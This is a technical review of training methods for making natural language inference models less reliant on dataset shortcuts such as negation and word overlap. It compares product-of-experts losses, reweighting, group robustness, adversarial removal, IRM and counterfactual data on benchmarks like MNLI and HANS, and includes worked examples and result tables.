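Suppose the bias model gives the labels 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the main model gives each a third. The product is then also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient on the main model's raw score (its logit) for the correct label is p̂_y − 1, and the further this is below zero, the more a training step raises that score. The gradient is −0.1 if the cue is right and −0.95 if it is wrong. The other losses give:

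| Loss | Gradient if the cue is right | Gradient if the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Reweighting | −0.07 | −0.63 |
| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | −0.007 | −0.60 |
| Product of experts | −0.10 | −0.95 |

Under both reweighting and the product, the cue-breaking item counts 9.5 times as much as the cue-consistent one, but the two methods diverge later in training. Suppose the main model has learned to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the cue-breaking item. Under reweighting, the gradient is now about −0.1, so the item has little further effect on training. The product is still split about evenly between the correct label and the cue's label, so its gradient is −0.51, and the main model has to become even more confident to outweigh the bias model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect and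 confirms that MNLI contains items on which a bias model is confidently wrong.

Reweighting also ignores how the bias model divides its probability among the wrong labels. Clark and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a synthetic cue that rules a label out: a token in the hypothesis that names the correct label only 3% of the time. A bias model then gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every item, so the weights are almost equal and the main model can still learn the cue. The product of experts uses all three probabilities, so it avoids this problem.

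### When the product cancels a cue

Take all the training items that contain a certain cue, and suppose that 90% of them have label A and 5% each have B and C. Suppose also that the main model has nothing but the cue to go on, and starts from a third for each label. In ordinary training, the average gradient on the score for A is

0.9 × (−0.67) + 0.1 × 0.33 ≈ −0.57,

so the main model moves towards A. In a product with a bias model that gives A exactly 0.9, it is

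0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The main model has no reason to move. The bias model already accounts for everything the cue predicts.

This works only if the bias model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If it gives A a probability of only 0.7, the average gradient is −0.2 and the main model still learns part of the cue. If it gives A 0.98, the average gradient is +0.08 and the main model starts to learn the opposite of the cue. An overconfident bias model can therefore do harm even when its predictions are no less accurate than a calibrated model's.

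The product also assumes that the cue and the rest of the item are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule under that assumption:

p(label | item) ∝ p(label | rest) × p(label | cue) / p(label).

The bias model supplies the factor for the cue, so the main model is left to learn the factor for the rest. The last term drops out when the labels are equally common. The assumption is doubtful in real NLI data. For instance, among contradictions, a hypothesis with "not" probably tends to come with an affirmative premise.

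To test what happens when the assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. On 80% of the training items, the first token matched the label 90% of the time and the last token was "0". On the remaining items, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias model received only the first token. The main model could learn that "1" meant the bias model was unreliable, and it learned to subtract the bias model's expected contribution from its own output. On test items ending in "1", it predicted the label named by the first token 22.5% of the time on average, compared with 33% for an unbiased model, so training had replaced the shortcut with a bias against that label.

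### Residual fitting and the learned-mixin

He and colleagues arrive at the same loss from another direction. Their method, DRiFt, first trains the bias model, then freezes it and adds its raw scores to the main model's:

L = −log softmax(f_bias + f_main)_y.

The main model has to supply whatever is missing from the bias model's scores, which is the "residual" in the paper's title. Adding raw scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, so with this loss DRiFt is a product of experts. He and colleagues rewrite it, leaving out a constant, as

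L = −log p_y + log Σ_k b_k p_k.

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows when the main model puts its probability on the same labels as the bias model, so it penalises agreement between them.

DRiFt assumes that the bias model learns only a cue, which He et al. concede isn't quite true. Even a classifier that ignores word order captures some of the sentences' meaning, and the main model gets less training on whatever the bias model already predicts.

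Clark and colleagues' answer to the independence problem is the learned-mixin, which lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each item:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b),  g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

Here *h* is the main model's last hidden layer and *w* is a learned vector. The formula keeps *g* positive, so the main model can reduce the bias model's influence almost to zero but can't invert its predictions. On the data with two added tokens, *g* was about zero where the first token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere, and the reversal disappeared.

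The added freedom creates another problem. In the example with the 90% cue, the loss is equally low whether *g* is 1 and the main model stays uniform, or *g* is 0 and the main model fully learns the cue. Clark and colleagues found that the second outcome sometimes occurs. They therefore add a penalty, *w*′ · H(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and *w*′ sets the strength. The penalty raises the loss when the bias model's contribution is flattened, but it can also push *g* above 1. At *g* = 2 in the same example, the loss is lowest when the main model gives A less than 3%, far below the third it should give. The method thus relies on a well-chosen penalty strength, which can't be determined from the training data.

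### Several cues and a loosely used name

SNLI and MNLI have more than one cue, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues extend the product by multiplying in several bias models. For the focal loss, they average the bias models instead. Multiplying assumes that the bias models don't pick up the same cue. If two of them gave A a probability of 0.9 because of the same word, their product would give A about 0.99, and the main model would again learn to avoid A.

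Papers also use the name "product of experts" loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each item's loss by a power of the bias model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to, and doesn't multiply the two models' probabilities. A cue-breaking item on which the bias model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 therefore gets the same low weight as a cue-consistent item on which it gives the right label 0.9. This leaves the balance of labels among items with the cue unchanged, so a main model that could use only the cue would still learn to give label A a probability of 0.9. Comparing results under this name therefore requires checking the formula each paper used.

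### Softening a teacher's answers

Down-weighting an item throws away whatever else it could teach. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep every item at full weight and change the target instead. Their confidence regularisation has three steps:

1. Give a teacher model, with the same architecture as the main model, ordinary training.
2. Soften the teacher's probabilities *t* on each item according to β, the bias model's probability for the correct label: s_k = t_k^(1−β) / Σ_j t_j^(1−β).
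3. Train the main model to reproduce the softened probabilities.

If β is 0, the teacher's probabilities stay the same. As β approaches 1, they move towards one third for each label. With β at 0.9, probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 become about 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. The main model still learns to favour the first label, but with less confidence.

The method assumes that the teacher labels items correctly even when the cue is misleading. The correct label enters the loss only through β, and the main model otherwise learns to match the teacher's predictions. When the cue is misleading, β is low, so softening barely changes those predictions. If the teacher predicts the wrong label because of the cue, the main model learns the same error at nearly full confidence.

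The example with the 90% cue shows how much these methods differ. The table gives the probability that a main model would learn to assign to A if the cue were its only input. For confidence regularisation, the cue is also the teacher's only input.

| Training | Learned probability of A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.90 |
| Reweighting | 0.49 |
| Confidence regularisation | 0.45 |
| Product of experts | 0.33 |
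| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | 0.09 |
| Deleting every item that the bias model gets right | 0.00 |

A real main model can also use the rest of the pair, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect. But reweighting and confidence regularisation weaken the cue without removing it, while the focal loss and deletion go too far and turn the cue into evidence against A. A model trained this way could do well on cue-breaking test items for a reason unrelated to inference.

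### Cues that nobody has identified

A hand-built bias model covers only the cues its builder thought of. Some methods are meant to produce a bias model automatically, on the assumption that models learn cues before anything harder.

For the experiments in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The number matched the label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test item where the number matched the label and wrong on almost all the others. A model trained on only a little data can therefore serve as a bias model. Utama and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the main model on a small random sample and run it on the rest of the training set. They go through the sample several times, because after a single pass the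 copy's predictions aren't confident enough to separate cue-consistent items from the others.

Sanh and colleagues instead used a small bias model, a BERT with 4 million parameters trained on all of MNLI, and combined it with a 110-million-parameter main model in a product of experts. They then sorted 1,000 training items on which the small model was confidently wrong. It had answered "contradiction" on 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" on 51%, mostly when the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. The small model had therefore learned the two best-known cues without being designed to. However, the researchers were looking for those two, and they noticed in passing that gloomy words such as "dull" also seemed to prompt "contradiction".

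Debiasing can fail when the bias model learns too much. When Sanh and colleagues used a bias model with 41 million parameters, the main model fell below chance on ordinary MNLI pairs. A strong bias model classifies most pairs correctly through sound inferences, and the product then trains the main model to contradict them. Two remedies restore some of the ordinary training signal. Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the product's loss. Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the bias model's probabilities during training by raising them to a power that falls from 1 towards a chosen minimum. If that minimum were 0, the last steps would be ordinary training, and the main model could relearn the cue.

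Just Train Twice, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, drops the bias model's probabilities and keeps only its mistakes. A first model gets a limited amount of ordinary training. The training items that it misclassifies form an error set E, and a second model trains with those items counted λ times:

L = λ Σ_{i in E} loss_i + Σ_{i not in E} loss_i.

The same λ applies to every cue, but the value that balances the labels depends on how often the cue is right. If the first model always answers A on items with a cue that is right 90% of the time, a λ of 18 gives all three labels equal weight, because 18 × 0.05 = 0.9. The same λ would leave A with about 11% of the weight for a cue that is right 70% of the time. The error set also includes pairs with wrong or disputed labels, and a high λ gives those pairs much more weight in the second model's training.

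In Learning from Failure, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues compare with theirs, the two models train side by side. The loss for the bias model favours items on which it is already confident, which exaggerates its reliance on whatever is easy. The main model's weight for each item is

log b_y / (log b_y + log p_y).

If the main model's probability is one third, this comes to about 0.09 when b_y is 0.9 and 0.73 when b_y is 0.05. Liu and colleagues criticise constantly updating both models as unstable, so they fix their error set once.

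All of these methods depend on cues being easier to learn than the inference relation. A small or briefly trained bias model would miss a cue that takes a large model and a lot of data to find, such as one that depends on a combination of words in both sentences. Some entailments are also simple, so a feature that is easy to learn isn't always a cue.

### Using group labels

If someone has marked which items contain the cue, no bias model is needed. For the negation cue in MNLI, the combination of cue (present or absent) and label gives six groups. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

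L = max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} loss_i,

where n_g is the number of items in group *g*. An entailed pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis belongs to a small group, which has little effect on the ordinary average. Here the group counts as much as any other, and more if its loss is highest.

Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training item and can overfit the small groups. A model can memorize a few hundred such items, which gives the group a low training loss. Grouping by negation also does not address the overlap cue, and each further cue multiplies the number of groups and makes them smaller.

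Simpler methods change how often each item appears in training. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) mentions sampling the classes equally often, which would hardly affect SNLI because its three labels are already balanced. Balancing the labels separately among items with and without the cue would change the training data more, but it requires discarding cue-consistent items or repeating the few cue-breaking ones.

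Last-layer retraining applies this balancing to only a small part of the model. After ordinary training, the researcher freezes the encoder and fits a new final layer on data with equal numbers from each group. Nguyen uses separate parts of the training data for the encoder and the final layer. This matters because an encoder that has memorised its training items makes them look easier than new ones, so a final layer fitted to the same items would be overconfident.

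This approach assumes that the frozen encoder already represents what the inference requires, and that the old final layer gave the cue too much weight. For BERT, this is plausible for swaps of subject and object, because Min, McCoy and colleagues fixed those errors with a few hundred extra examples. It is less plausible for passives, where extra examples of swaps hardly helped.

### Removing the cue from the representation

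Other methods try to make the cue unavailable. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from the idea of predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label. A cue in the hypothesis is no help with that task. Predicting whole sentences is impractical, but Bayes' rule turns the objective into

log p(premise | hypothesis, label) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis).

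Belinkov and colleagues treat the last term as a constant and train the model to raise the first term while lowering the second. In practice, they attach an extra classifier that predicts the label from the encoded hypothesis. They train this classifier to predict as well as it can, but they reverse the sign of its gradient before passing it to the hypothesis encoder, so the encoder learns to make the classifier fail.

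Treating the last term as constant assumes that the premise and hypothesis are unrelated unless the label is known. This is false in SNLI, because workers wrote each hypothesis about a particular premise.

A second version replaces some premises with random ones from other pairs and penalises the model for still predicting the original label. This penalty is appropriate only if the new premise makes the original label wrong, which is usually not the case for neutral pairs. For example, a hypothesis about a birthday party is likely to be neutral with respect to a random photo caption too.

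Adversarial training can teach an encoder to fool one classifier without removing the hypothesis-only cues from its output. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) froze the hypothesis encoder after adversarial training and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. A classifier reached 63% accuracy even on the output of an encoder with random weights, apparently because the pretrained word vectors already carry the cues. The version of adversarial training with random premises removed more of the cues but also made the encoder less useful for inference.

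These experiments used InferSent, which encodes the two sentences separately. BERT reads them together, so it has no separate hypothesis vector to clean.

Linear erasure works on the finished vectors instead of on training. The researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the cue in a sentence vector *h*, takes the direction *u* (of length 1) that the classifier uses, and subtracts it:

h′ = h − (u · h) u.

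That classifier can no longer detect the cue. Other directions may still encode it, so one repeats the procedure until no linear classifier can detect it. Nonlinear classifiers might still detect it, and the layers after the erased vector may well be nonlinear.

A more basic objection applies to both kinds of removal. He and colleagues argue that the features themselves aren't biased, only their relation to the label is. A model that can't tell whether the hypothesis contains "not" can't use negation as a cue, but it also can't judge negated sentences correctly.

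### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) leaves the cue in place and looks for a predictor that works equally well under different conditions. It needs training data divided into "environments" in which the cue has different strengths. The loss is

L = Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w · f)‖² at w = 1 ].

R_e(f) is the average loss of model *f* in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies the model's scores. If making the scores larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to *w* isn't zero there and the model is penalized. Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that assigns 80% probability to the label the cue indicates is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so it is penalized in both. A model can avoid the penalty by using a rule that is equally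 reliable in every environment.

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on NLI in steps, from a toy problem to natural data. In the toy problem, the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. They flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, which made this rule 75% reliable, and added a final letter that predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A model trained the ordinary way relied on the final letter, scoring 85% on the training data and 0% when the cue was reversed. A model trained with IRM scored 75% on the training data and 100% with the cue reversed, as the theory predicts.

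Next they trained BERT on SNLI with an artificial token in each hypothesis, which named the correct label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. The columns give accuracy on test sets in which the token is right 80%, 33% and 0% of the time:

| Training | 80% | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no token in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, with token | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
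| IRM, with token | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

In the last column, IRM recovers a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the token. It also has less to correct than in the toy problem. The token is right only 80% of the time, and BERT can learn to classify about 90% of SNLI pairs correctly without it, so even ordinary training doesn't make BERT rely on it completely.

For natural cues, nobody can set the strength by adding tokens. Dranker and colleagues therefore trained a bias model, sorted the items by whether it was right, wrong or undecided, and sampled from these sets to build the environments. IRM sounds as if it could do without knowledge of the cue, but used in this way it needs the same bias model as a product of experts. The results, in accuracy for the hypothesis cues on SNLI and in macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) for overlap on MNLI, were:

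| Test items | Hypothesis cues, ordinary | Hypothesis cues, IRM | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear cue | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Cue-consistent | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Cue-breaking | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The gains on cue-breaking items are 2.5 and 1.5 points. IRM's scores on those items have standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.9 points across seeds, so the gain on overlap could easily be chance. Annotators also agreed less on the cue-breaking SNLI items, which limits how high any model can score on them.

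On HANS, IRM did worse than ordinary training. Dranker and colleagues suspect that HANS has a different kind of bias from their environments. Their own breakdown suggests a more specific explanation, because IRM had improved on entailed pairs with little overlap but become slightly worse on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which are the only kind in the cue-breaking half of HANS.

In experiments that varied one factor at a time, IRM tended to beat ordinary training when a large share of the items contained the cue, the cue was strong, and there was plenty of data. When any of these was missing, ordinary training often did better. Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Those failures are easy to spot, because accuracy is just as poor on the training data.

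### Generated and counterfactual data

The last family of methods keeps ordinary training and changes the dataset. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. To keep the labels accurate, they also trained it to assign each hypothesis a low probability when given the wrong label, and discarded pairs if a separate NLI model assigned their label a low probability.

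Wu and colleagues then filtered the data with the *z* statistic that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues use to test whether a word is associated with a label. They applied it to single words, two-word sequences, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter builds a new dataset batch by batch. At each step it finds the features with the highest *z* for each label in the data accepted so far, and rejects new items that would strengthen those associations. At first it rejected about 85% of the pairs generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the crowd workers' cues. Wu and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further to make it less likely to generate such pairs. The final datasets have about 930,000 to 1.14 million pairs for SNLI, depending on whether the filter is also applied to the original pairs.

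The filter assumes that none of the listed features should predict the label, the criterion Eisenstein criticised as too broad. Word overlap, for example, is partly a consequence of real entailment. The NLI model that checks label quality was also trained on the original, skewed data, so it may reject correctly labelled pairs whose labels go against the cues in that data.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* instead adds edited copies of existing pairs. It ranks two-word sequences in SNLI by

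log(count(w, label)) × log(p(label | w) / p(label)),

which favours phrases that are both common and strongly tied to a label. For pairs whose hypotheses contain the top 20, GPT-5-mini rewrites the premise with as few changes as possible so that a different label becomes correct. The hypothesis stays the same. Two language models check each result, and both must approve it. Training uses 14,631 original pairs, their 14,631 edited versions and a random sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs, as many as the other two sets together. The sample is drawn afresh for each pass so that the model doesn't forget the original task.

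The method can only neutralise the phrases on its list, and it depends on the language model not adding new patterns to the premises it edits. GPT-5-mini both edits the premises and serves as one of the two checkers, so it may miss patterns it introduced.

The choice of new labels also leaves part of the cue in place. Contradictions always become entailments, and entailments become contradictions. The phrase "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions in SNLI, therefore ends up in equal numbers of contradictions and entailments and in no neutral pairs. A model can no longer guess the label from the phrase, but it can still rule out neutral.

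## The trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and robustness

A debiasing method discourages a model from using a cue that usually gives the right answer on in-distribution test pairs, so accuracy on those pairs may well fall. Published changes in accuracy range from a slight gain to a loss of more than 60 points. Much of that variation depends on how often the cue is right and how well the model can do without it.

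### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Let *s* be the share of cue-consistent items in a test set, *c* the model's accuracy on them, and *b* its accuracy on the cue-breaking items. Overall accuracy is then

*A* = *s* · *c* + (1 − *s*) · *b*.

Debiasing usually lowers *c*, the accuracy on cue-consistent items, and raises *b*, the accuracy on cue-breaking ones. If a share *s* of the items is cue-consistent, *b* must rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) points for each point *c* falls to keep overall accuracy *A* the same. Among MNLI's training pairs with full word overlap, 89% support the overlap heuristic, so *b* must rise about eight points for each point *c* falls. On HANS, where half the items are cue-breaking, *b* must rise only one point. The same change in a model can therefore raise its HANS score and lower its score on MNLI's overlap pairs.

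The loss isn't always necessary. Suppose a model has to choose between entailment and non-entailment for pairs with full overlap. It can work out the relation in 80% of them, whatever the label, and has no idea about the other 20%. When unsure, it can follow the heuristic or toss a coin:

| When unsure | Cue-consistent | Cue-breaking | MNLI's mix (89% cue-consistent) | HANS's mix (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
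| Follow the heuristic | 100% | 80% | 97.8% | 90% |
| Toss a coin | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Tossing a coin instead of following the cue lowers accuracy by 7.8 points on MNLI's mix of examples. In general, if the model can't determine the relation for a share *u* of the items, and the cue is right on a share *s* of those, giving up the cue lowers accuracy by *u*(*s* − ½). The loss is zero if the model can always determine the relation or if the cue carries no information. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, because the cue helps with the pairs the model can't resolve.

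As the last column shows, a model can't raise its HANS average by guessing instead of using the heuristic. It has to identify the correct relation more often, for instance on pairs where it could have worked out the relation but used to follow the cue instead.

Several debiasing methods aimed at lexical overlap lose between one and three points of accuracy on MNLI. Pairs with full overlap, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, can't account for all of that loss. MNLI's training set has 2,419 of them, or 0.6% of the total. If the share is similar in the test data, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only 0.6 points overall, so the rest of the loss must be on other pairs.

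### Where the accuracy goes

Debiasing can lower in-distribution accuracy partly because the model gives up predictive information, and partly because it learns less from down-weighted pairs that may still be useful. Debiasing can also overcorrect, so that the main model misclassifies entailed pairs with high lexical overlap.

An experiment by He and colleagues comes close to isolating the accuracy lost when debiasing discards useful training data. They put a label name in front of each SNLI hypothesis, as in "entailment and …". This prefix was the correct label in a chosen share of the training pairs and random in the rest. In the test set, it was always random. With a share of 90%, accuracy after ordinary training fell by about 20 points. Deleting exactly the pairs in which the prefix revealed the label preserved much more accuracy, but there was still a loss when the share was high. Since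 the prefix was no help on the test set, the remaining loss came from having fewer training pairs.

Deletion did far more damage with natural cues. He and colleagues deleted every MNLI pair that their hand-built bias model got right and trained BERT on the rest. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On the lexical overlap items in HANS, it almost exactly reversed the heuristic, getting about 5% of the entailed pairs and 96% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with 99% and 4% after ordinary training. These accuracies are calculated from the F1 scores that He and colleagues report for each label, which is possible because the two labels are equally common in HANS.

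### Is the cost inevitable?

He et al. expect their method, DRiFt, to lose some in-distribution accuracy. It is designed for test data that differs from the training data, so it doesn't maximise accuracy on the training distribution, and it also shrinks the effective training set. Karimi Mahabadi et al. likewise point out that the cues debiasing removes are useful in-distribution.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues call the loss of in-distribution accuracy only "seemingly inevitable". They argue that a model that had learned a more general rule should still get the unambiguous items right, including those that contain the cue. A drop in accuracy on these items would suggest that debiasing had merely biased the model in another direction.

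I think these views are mostly about different losses. 

Losing a cue's information lowers in-distribution accuracy whenever the model is unsure. Debiasing can also lower accuracy by wasting training signal, but a better method might avoid this.

Utama and colleagues looked into this with a product of experts trained on MNLI against word overlap. Most of its lost accuracy was on items that the bias model could solve. Adding the bias model back at test time restored the accuracy but wiped out the gain on HANS. They conclude that the main model had too little incentive to learn from those items, though the result would look the same if the loss came from giving up the cue. Their confidence regularisation is better evidence, because it keeps every pair at full weight and didn't lose accuracy. The table compares it with other methods of 2019 and 2020, all applied to BERT and aimed at overlap:

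| Study | Method | MNLI matched, before and after | HANS average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DRiFt | 84.5% → 81.7% | 52% → 69% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | product of experts | 84.5% → 84.2% | 61.9% → 66.3% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.5% → 84.0% | 61.9% → 69.3% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 84.5% → 82.8% | 61.9% → 72.0% |
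| Utama and colleagues | product of experts | 84.6% → 83.0% | 61.1% → 69.2% |
| Utama and colleagues | confidence regularisation | 84.6% → 84.7% | 61.1% → 69.1% |

The HANS averages for DRiFt are converted from its F1 scores. Confidence regularisation matches the product of experts on HANS without the drop in MNLI accuracy. Not all of its gain comes from targeting the cue, since training on an ordinary teacher's unsoftened answers alone raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

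It does less well against hypothesis cues. With a hypothesis-only bias model, it raised accuracy on MNLI's matched hard subset from 76.8% to 78.3% without losing in-distribution accuracy. The product of experts gained twice as much, reaching 79.8%, but lost about a point on the ordinary development set.

Debiasing can also reduce in-distribution accuracy when the cue is very strong. Utama and colleagues tested the methods on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to identify duplicate questions. Overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. The bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most of the softened targets are nearly uniform and give the main model little to learn from. Accuracy on duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0% with confidence regularisation and to 80.8% with the product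 of experts.

The overcorrection can be seen on PAWS, a test set of question pairs with high word overlap. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9% but lowered it on duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularisation changed the two scores less, to 19.8% and 91.0%. If both labels count equally, the product of experts still has the higher average accuracy, 60% compared with 55%. At least on this test set, confidence regularisation loses less accuracy on duplicates because it debiases the model less.

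### What the hard subsets add

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report SNLI accuracy overall and on Gururangan's hard subset. FastText got 67% of the test items right, so the weighted sum also gives the accuracy on the easy ones:

| Main model | Training | All items | Hard | Easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 95.5% |
| BERT | product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 94.0% |
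| BERT | debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| InferSent | ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% | 91.8% |
| InferSent | product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| InferSent | debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% | 73.8% |

InferSent with the focal loss scores about the same on easy and hard items, as one would expect of a model that ignores hypothesis cues. However, the gap closes mostly because accuracy falls 18 points on the easy items, while it rises only four on the hard ones. BERT loses much less accuracy on easy items relative to its gains on hard ones, presumably because it can judge more of the easy pairs without the cue.

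On MNLI, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the hard mismatched development items from 77.6% to 79.2% without lowering its overall accuracy, which rose from 84.5% to 84.9%. A hypothesis-only classifier gets only about 52% of the mismatched items right, and the hard items are the ones it gets wrong, so a one-point gain on the hard items offsets a loss of about one point on the rest.

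These gains are specific to the cue each bias model targets. The product of experts aimed at hypothesis cues slightly lowered accuracy on HANS, to 60.4%, and the one aimed at overlap raised accuracy on the hard subset by only 0.4 points. Using both bias models together kept most of both gains, with 78.6% on the hard subset and 68.0% on HANS.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten other datasets, not counting MNLI. Both of their methods improved accuracy on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. They tuned the strength of debiasing on each dataset's own development data, so the gains would probably be smaller without such data.

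### Weaker gains on the stress tests

He et al. found much smaller gains on Naik's stress tests than on HANS. When the bias model used the overlap features, BERT's F1 on entailed pairs rose from 2.4 to 4.3 on the negation test and fell from 19.2 to 15.0 on the overlap test. With a hypothesis-only bias model, the scores were somewhat better, at 7.3 and 27.5 respectively.

They suspect that phrases like "and true is true" disturb the model in ways unrelated to the cues. One of their results supports this. The bias model, which uses little except overlap, negation and length, had an F1 of 56.7 on the entailed pairs of the overlap test, almost three times BERT's. If reduced overlap were the main thing misleading BERT, the bias model should have done worse. Debiasing did raise BERT's F1 on antonyms, from 66 to about 75, whichever bias model they used. They suggest that this is a by-product of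 training on harder pairs.

### Finding cues automatically and comparing methods

Those studies used different bias models and training settings, and their baselines on HANS differ by ten points. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) compares several methods under the same conditions, using cues found automatically.

To find the cues, the researchers gave GPT-4o batches of unlabelled MNLI pairs and asked for surface patterns that the task doesn't require. Each pattern came with a line of Python code that tests whether a pair contains it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code, and 172 of the 625 proposals remained after this check and the removal of duplicates. The researchers then tested which patterns were associated with a label, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and selected ten. Three measure word overlap, six involve negation or words like "always" and "never",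 and one compares the lengths of the two sentences.

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, they had GPT-4o edit pairs to remove it without changing the correct label. The Python code confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B judged the label of the edited pair without seeing the original one. They then measured

Δp = average of [p(cue's label | edited pair) − p(cue's label | original pair)].

Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points on average, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 8. A model counts as using a pattern if the drop is statistically significant and exceeds 3 points. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. A control experiment applied the same test to sentiment classifiers, with words such as "excellent" that are part of what the task measures. None of the 13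 patterns tested met the criteria.

The size of Δp is hard to interpret. Reducing overlap means paraphrasing, which can make a real entailment harder to recognise even for a model that uses no shortcut. The edits also often remove several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat Δp as an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. A human reviewer agreed that the original label still applied in 45 of 50 edited NLI pairs.

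The negative results need caution too. Of the ten patterns, the one that BERT supposedly doesn't use, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, is the most strongly associated with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a model needn't use a pattern just because it correlates strongly with a label. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation did, and they had only 27 edited pairs. By their own estimate, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

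They then trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with each method, three times each. The table gives their HANS averages and the mean of their scores on the three non-entailed groups. The entailed column is calculated from these two:

| Method | BERT: average | entailed | non-entailed | RoBERTa: average | entailed | non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 99.4% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 98.5% | 50.5% |
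| Product of experts | 63.8% | 94.8% | 32.9% | 78.0% | 97.1% | 58.9% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 93.5% | 36.5% | 78.6% | 95.4% | 61.7% |
| SCER (penalises reliance on negation) | 59.6% | 97.9% | 21.3% | 75.3% | 98.7% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 56.8% | 97.3% | 16.3% | 76.7% | 97.6% | 55.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 85.2% | 31.2% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 50.6% |
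| Linear erasure | 57.3% | 74.6% | 40.1% | 71.6% | 70.7% | 72.4% |

The paper's scores contradict its claim that accuracy on entailed items stays above 97% for every method except linear erasure. Half of HANS is entailed, so entailed accuracy is twice the overall accuracy minus the non-entailed accuracy. For the product of experts on BERT, this gives 2 × 63.84 − 32.89 = 94.8%, and for Just Train Twice it gives only 85.2%. The figures for linear erasure are also inconsistent, since the paper reports 59.0% on entailed items for RoBERTa but its other scores imply 70.7%.

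The product of experts raises BERT's accuracy by 27 points on non-entailed items and lowers it by nearly five on entailed ones. Just Train Twice gains almost as much on non-entailed items but loses 14 points on entailed ones, an overcorrection that the paper's summary does not show.

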